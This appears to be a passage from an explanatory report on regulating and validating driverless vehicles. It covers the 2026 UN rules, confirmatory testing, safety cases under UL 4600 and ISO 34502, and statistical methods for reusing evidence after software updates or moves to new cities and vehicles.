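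An authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, and can run its own confirmatory tests. The forum has been negotiating guidance on how these should work. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a European Commission proposal on how to choose scenarios. An assessor would draw on the system description and the claims in the safety case, could use simulation, and could test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Tests outside the ODD are useful because a car has to detect that it has left the conditions it can handle.

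SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed a narrower purpose for confirmatory tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They would check that the maker's own test results are accurate, except for road tests, which nobody can repeat precisely. The assessor could still ask the maker for evidence on additional scenarios. That evidence matters because repeating the maker's tests can expose false or careless results but can't reveal a hazard the maker left out.

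Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an assessor who finds an apparent failure would give the results to the maker, who would run the same tests. If the results match, the maker would have to develop a remedy. If they differ, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy and agree on the next step.

This procedure could favor a system that fails only some of the time. Suppose the system fails a scenario in one run out of five on average, and the assessor sees a failure. If the maker repeats the test once, the system has an 80% chance of passing, and a pass would make a real fault look like a disagreement between laboratories. The maker would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again, or 59 if the system failed once in 20 runs. The guidance should therefore require a fixed number of repeats and count the original failure with them.

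### Why the rules have few pass marks

A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One reason is that the rules cover systems for everything from motorway driving to complex city streets. A test of how a taxi handles a crowded crossing would be pointless for a lorry that never leaves the motorway. Carmakers' associations welcomed the approach because it leaves room for new technology.

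The older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, shows what a more test-based rule looks like. It applies to roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, where a short list of tests covers much of what can go wrong. The tests include a stationary obstacle, a car cutting in, and a car ahead that changes lane and reveals a stopped one. For a cut-in by a slower car, subject to conditions on how long its sideways movement was visible, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

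v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin a car needs to match the other's speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before it brakes fully. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. Anyone with accurate measurements can tell whether a car met this requirement. Regulation No. 157 also includes an audit and a drive in real traffic, so even this rule doesn't depend on track tests alone.

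No such formula exists for a child who might run out from behind a van, since the right speed depends on whether a school is nearby, the time of day and what the driver can see. The 2026 rules instead use a competent and careful driver as the standard. Consumer Reports and the Alliance, which disagree about much else, both object that the draft doesn't specify how to measure whether a system is as good as this driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance would let makers explain how they apply the standard and doesn't presume that any one approach is better.

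The lack of pass marks also leaves makers unsure when they have tested enough. The Alliance complains that the draft provides no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation and so could create an open-ended duty to test. An authority could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with the maker on the required confidence, the tolerated failure rate and the stopping rule before testing starts.

### When the rules take effect

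Reports conflict on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), which repeats the UN press release, both give a date about one month after adoption. The secretary of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

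The later date is right for Regulation No. 185. The parties have six months to object from the formal notice of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, which would take 13 of the 62 parties, the Regulation would enter into force on adoption, around 30 January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Global Technical Regulation has formally existed since 24 June 2026, when twelve parties voted for it and three abstained. But it doesn't bind carmakers until a country brings it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each member should start that process, and that any member that decides it can't adopt the text must explain why in writing.

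Guidance on applying the rules may arrive after the Regulation itself. The working party forwarded its draft guidance in September 2026 for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities that receive applications in February may have to work from the draft.

### Europe, China and the United States

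Since 2022, the EU has approved driverless vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426, which combines scenario tests with an audit, checks on simulators and in-service reporting. In the recitals, the European Commission explains that such systems are too complex for tests alone, so makers must also document that their system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation also suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To support this with 95% confidence from driving alone, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. That is nearly three times Waymo's total mileage, so a maker entering the market has to support the figure with modelling and staged tests.

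Even with this level of detail, authorities needed help to apply the regulation consistently. The European Commission (2025) has published an interpretation and two addenda, the second of which covers the tests that authorities run and the definition of the ODD. In 2026 it amended the regulation for cars that park themselves, adding safety requirements and selected test scenarios before allowing such cars to be approved in unlimited numbers. Like Regulation No. 157, the amendment relies on set scenarios for a narrow task, in this case parking at very low speed.

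China supports the UN text and is preparing a national regulation with more detailed provisions, its representative told the working party in January 2026. The level of detail may be similar to that of a method China presented in 2025 for testing compliance with traffic rules. That method covers 12 driving tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, using simulation, closed sites and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025). Standard criteria make it easier to compare companies, but a long list makes chance failures more likely. If a car had to meet all 398 criteria and had an independent 1% chance of failing each one, it would pass only about 2% of the time, so testers would need a rule on repeating failed tests.

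In the US, by contrast, makers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are on the road. One such investigation preceded the school-bus recall. By law, the standards must be objective, so that a maker can determine for itself whether it complies. The Alliance argues that several UN requirements aren't objective in this sense, including the rule that the ADS "shall not cause collisions". It also argues that a federal standard can't simply incorporate traffic laws, which vary between states and often call for judgement. The Alliance nevertheless supported adopting the UN text.

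Self-certification gives in-service evidence a larger role, but operators are required to supply little of it. Consumer Reports wants them to report mileage with the ADS engaged, whether the car had left its ODD, and whether remote staff were involved. The last item would have been relevant to the case of the Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. NHTSA has instead asked to renew its crash-reporting programme with lighter requirements, which it says focus on safety-critical information.

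### UL 4600 and ISO 34502

Makers can build their evidence around two voluntary standards, which treat staged and natural evidence differently. One of them, UL 4600, is a standard for safety cases first published in 2020. It lists topics that a safety case must address, along with common errors in reasoning, and it requires someone independent of the developers to assess the safety case. It sets no required mileage and no pass mark for any test. Under UL 4600, a simulation result counts only if the maker also justifies trusting the simulator, and a track result counts only if the maker argues that the track is enough like the road.

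Natural events mainly test the claims in the safety case. Under UL 4600, the maker defines safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim is no longer true. For example, a maker might claim that remote staff wrongly let a car pass a school bus in fewer than one in 10,000 requests. If the service record showed three errors in 5,000 requests, the claim would be in serious doubt even if nobody had been hurt. The maker would then have to correct the system or the argument without waiting for a crash.

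ISO 34502, published in 2022, describes scenario-based testing for automated driving on limited-access highways. Testers first use recordings of ordinary traffic to establish which speeds, gaps and manoeuvres are reasonably foreseeable, and can add dangerous combinations from crash data. They then run scenarios across those ranges in simulation or on a track, and can judge the results against a reference driver model.

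A gap in the recorded traffic data has different effects under the two standards. Under ISO 34502, a manoeuvre missing from the data may fall outside the foreseeable range, in which case testers won't stage it. Under UL 4600, an assessor can question why the maker thought the data were complete, but whether this exposes the gap depends on the assessor's skill. A maker can use the standards together by including scenario tests as evidence in a safety case.

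### Favourable evidence and familiar tests

Critics fear that a maker will use a safety case to present only the evidence that favors it. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The maker writes the claims, selects the scenarios, often owns the simulator, and may choose the human driver used for comparison. These choices can decide the result even when all the data are accurate. For instance, Waymo's comparison with a human driver in Santa Monica depended heavily on the assumed approach speed.

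Defenders of safety cases reply that fixed tests can be abused in a different way, because makers design products to pass them, as carmakers did with the IIHS small overlap test. With a safety case, the authority may question any part of the maker's argument, so the maker can't prepare for a single known test.

This reply shows that fixed tests are insufficient, but not that safety cases are honest. A maker that selects favourable evidence and one that designs to a test both exploit advance control over what the authority will see. The best protection in either system is evidence the maker did not choose, such as randomly drawn scenarios or complete in-service records. The UN rules allow both, but an authority that only repeats tests from the safety case loses much of this protection.

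The authority also needs people who can tell a weak safety argument from a strong one. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess an ADS across the full range of real situations. If it is right, nobody else could check the maker's own assessment either, so that assessment is no more reassuring. Requiring every system to pass a short set of fixed tests would help an inexperienced authority reject the worst ones while it learns to examine safety cases.

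### Evidence from earlier use

Approval depends on evidence about a particular system, but makers keep changing their systems. The traditional way to reuse a service record is a "proven in use" argument. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a maker substitute this argument for some of the development evidence a component would otherwise need. The component must have a well-documented history, and the maker must analyse any change to the component or its conditions of use.

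The record also has to be very long. For functions whose failure would be most dangerous, the rate of observed incidents must be below one per billion hours, at 70% confidence. Without any incidents, the required time is

−ln(0.3) / 10⁻⁹ = 1.2 billion hours

A brake controller can meet this requirement, since five million cars driven for 400 hours a year accumulate two billion hours annually. Driverless fleets are far smaller. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours, less than 1% of the requirement. The least critical of the standard's four levels requires 12 million hours, and Waymo's total would fall just short of that even if the cars had run the same software throughout and never had an incident.

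A proven-in-use argument might still work for parts of a driverless car, such as its brakes or a radar unit. It works less well for the driving software, because each release changes the software and each new city changes its conditions of use.

### Giving an old record partial credit

Proven-in-use rules come close to accepting or rejecting the whole record, whereas conservative Bayesian inference can give it partial weight. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new software release, so in the conservative method the analyst makes only one or two statements about the rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Reliability researchers including Strigini and Zhao have applied this method to self-driving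 cars.

Suppose that, from the old release's record, analysts are 95% sure it had at most 0.1 serious crashes per million miles. From tests and a review of the changes, they are also 90% sure that the update has made nothing worse. In the worst case, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the new release also has a rate of at most 0.1.

A regulator wants to know whether the rate is at most 0.3. The least favourable prior puts the 85% at exactly 0.1 and the remaining 15% just above 0.3. After m million miles without a serious crash, the confidence that the rate is at most 0.3 is at least

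0.85e^(−0.1m) / (0.85e^(−0.1m) + 0.15e^(−0.3m))

This gives about 95% after six million miles and 98% after ten million. The ordinary bound for clean trials, which ignores the old release, requires ten million miles to reach 95%, so using the old record reduces the miles needed by about four million.

The saving depends on the analysts' confidence in the update. If they are only 50% sure it is harmless, the starting figure falls from 85% to 45%, and the new release needs almost 16 million clean miles. The ordinary bound requires fewer miles because it does not include the analysts' doubts.

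If the regulator asks for a rate of at most 0.1, the confidence stays at 85% however far the fleet drives without a crash, because the worst-case prior puts the other 15% just above 0.1, and crash-free driving can't distinguish that rate from 0.1. After a single crash, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero, because the worst-case prior then puts the 85% at a rate of zero, which the crash rules out. To avoid this, the analysts have to state the lowest rate they consider possible. With a minimum of 0.01, one crash in ten million miles leaves 77% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3.

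Most of the dispute will be about the 90%. A developer could support it with its record of earlier updates. If 29 similar updates in a row made nothing worse, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one makes something worse is about 10%. But this assumes the developer would have noticed any harm, and Waymo's September 2025 release went out with a fault in how cars behaved around school buses.

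### New software

Sometimes a maker can argue that earlier test results still apply after an update. For example, a new typeface on the passenger's screen should not affect braking, provided the screen can't slow down the driving computer or send it commands. The maker has to identify what changed, trace everything that depends on it, and repeat the tests on those parts. This works best when the software is divided into modules with few connections between them.

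It works poorly for a retrained neural network, since new training examples about cyclists may change how the network responds to pushchairs. The maker then has to compare behaviour. Suppose engineers feed three million miles of recorded driving to both releases, and both make exactly the same decisions throughout. The replay stays valid until the releases first make a different decision. With 95% confidence, they differ no more than about once per million miles, and therefore

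new crash rate ≤ old crash rate + 1 per million miles

The bound is loose compared with Waymo's injury-crash rate of 0.67 per million miles, because it allows for every difference to cause a crash. If the engineers could show that at most one difference in 100 leads to an injury, the possible increase would shrink to 0.01 per million miles. Two networks' steering and braking outputs will differ slightly at almost every moment, so the engineers also have to define which differences are harmless and defend that choice.

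Repeating staged tests is a more general check, especially if both releases face the same scenarios. Suppose an update raises the failure rate in a set of pedestrian scenarios from 1% to 1.5%. If each release faces its own random sample, the testers need about 7,700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If both releases face identical scenarios, the testers can look only at the scenarios that one release passes and the other fails. Six new failures with no new successes would be fairly strong evidence of a decline. If the update fixed nothing, six new failures would typically appear within about 1,200 scenarios.

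A result from the repeated tests still needs weighting by exposure. In the earlier invented example, pedestrians and cut-ins each caused one failure per million situations. An update that made pedestrian failures 50% more common and halved cut-in failures would leave the total at two per million, but pedestrians would be worse off, and an authority might reasonably reject the update.

### A new city

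When a fleet moves to another city, analysts can reuse the conditional failure probabilities from staged tests if they measure exposure again. With the same invented figures, the expected total rises from 2 to 3.5 per million if pedestrians step out three times as often in the new city and cut-ins are half as common. The maker can measure the new frequencies with human-driven cars before any driverless car arrives.

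Reweighting can't help with a hazard that the old city lacked. A fleet from a warm city, for example, has no failure rate for snow to reweight. The maker has to stage the new hazard, record it with safety drivers aboard, or exclude it from the ODD. Even familiar hazards may become harder to handle if road markings, pedestrian habits or the colour of emergency vehicles differ.

IIHS's results for Waymo are evidence against assuming that a system's advantage over human drivers will be about the same in the next city. Someone who applied the Phoenix reduction to San Francisco would have predicted little more than a third of the crash rate that IIHS found there.

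Under the 1958 agreement, legal approval granted in one country can be valid in another without new evidence. The UN draft requires the ADS to obey local traffic rules wherever it operates, but the Alliance finds the draft unclear on how to handle changes to the ODD after certification. SAE had asked in December 2025 for clarification of the safety-case duty when the area of operation changes, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. A sensible rule would keep the approval valid but require the maker to show, before driverless service starts in the new area, which hazards and frequencies differ there and how it has tested for them.

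### A new vehicle

Moving the same software to another vehicle can change every conditional failure probability. Sensors mounted higher may see over parked cars but miss a small child close to the bumper. A heavier vehicle may need longer to stop, and a wider one leaves less room for a cyclist.

A small difference in braking can turn a near miss into a collision. From 25 mph, a car that brakes at 8.3 m/s² stops in about 7.5 metres. A van that brakes at 7 m/s² is still moving at about 10 mph after that distance. If the car stopped just short of a pedestrian, the van would hit that pedestrian, even though the software made the same decision at the same moment.

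Some of the evidence still applies when the company changes vehicles. How often pedestrians step out in a district doesn't depend much on which vehicle the company uses, and tests of whether the planner yields at a junction may carry over if the new sensors give it equivalent information. Results that depend on perception, stopping distance or the vehicle's size need new tests. The company can run the old and new vehicles through matched track scenarios, update the simulator with the measured differences, and repeat the full simulated set. Until the new vehicle has driven enough miles, the old vehicle's crash record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that these comparisons support applying it.
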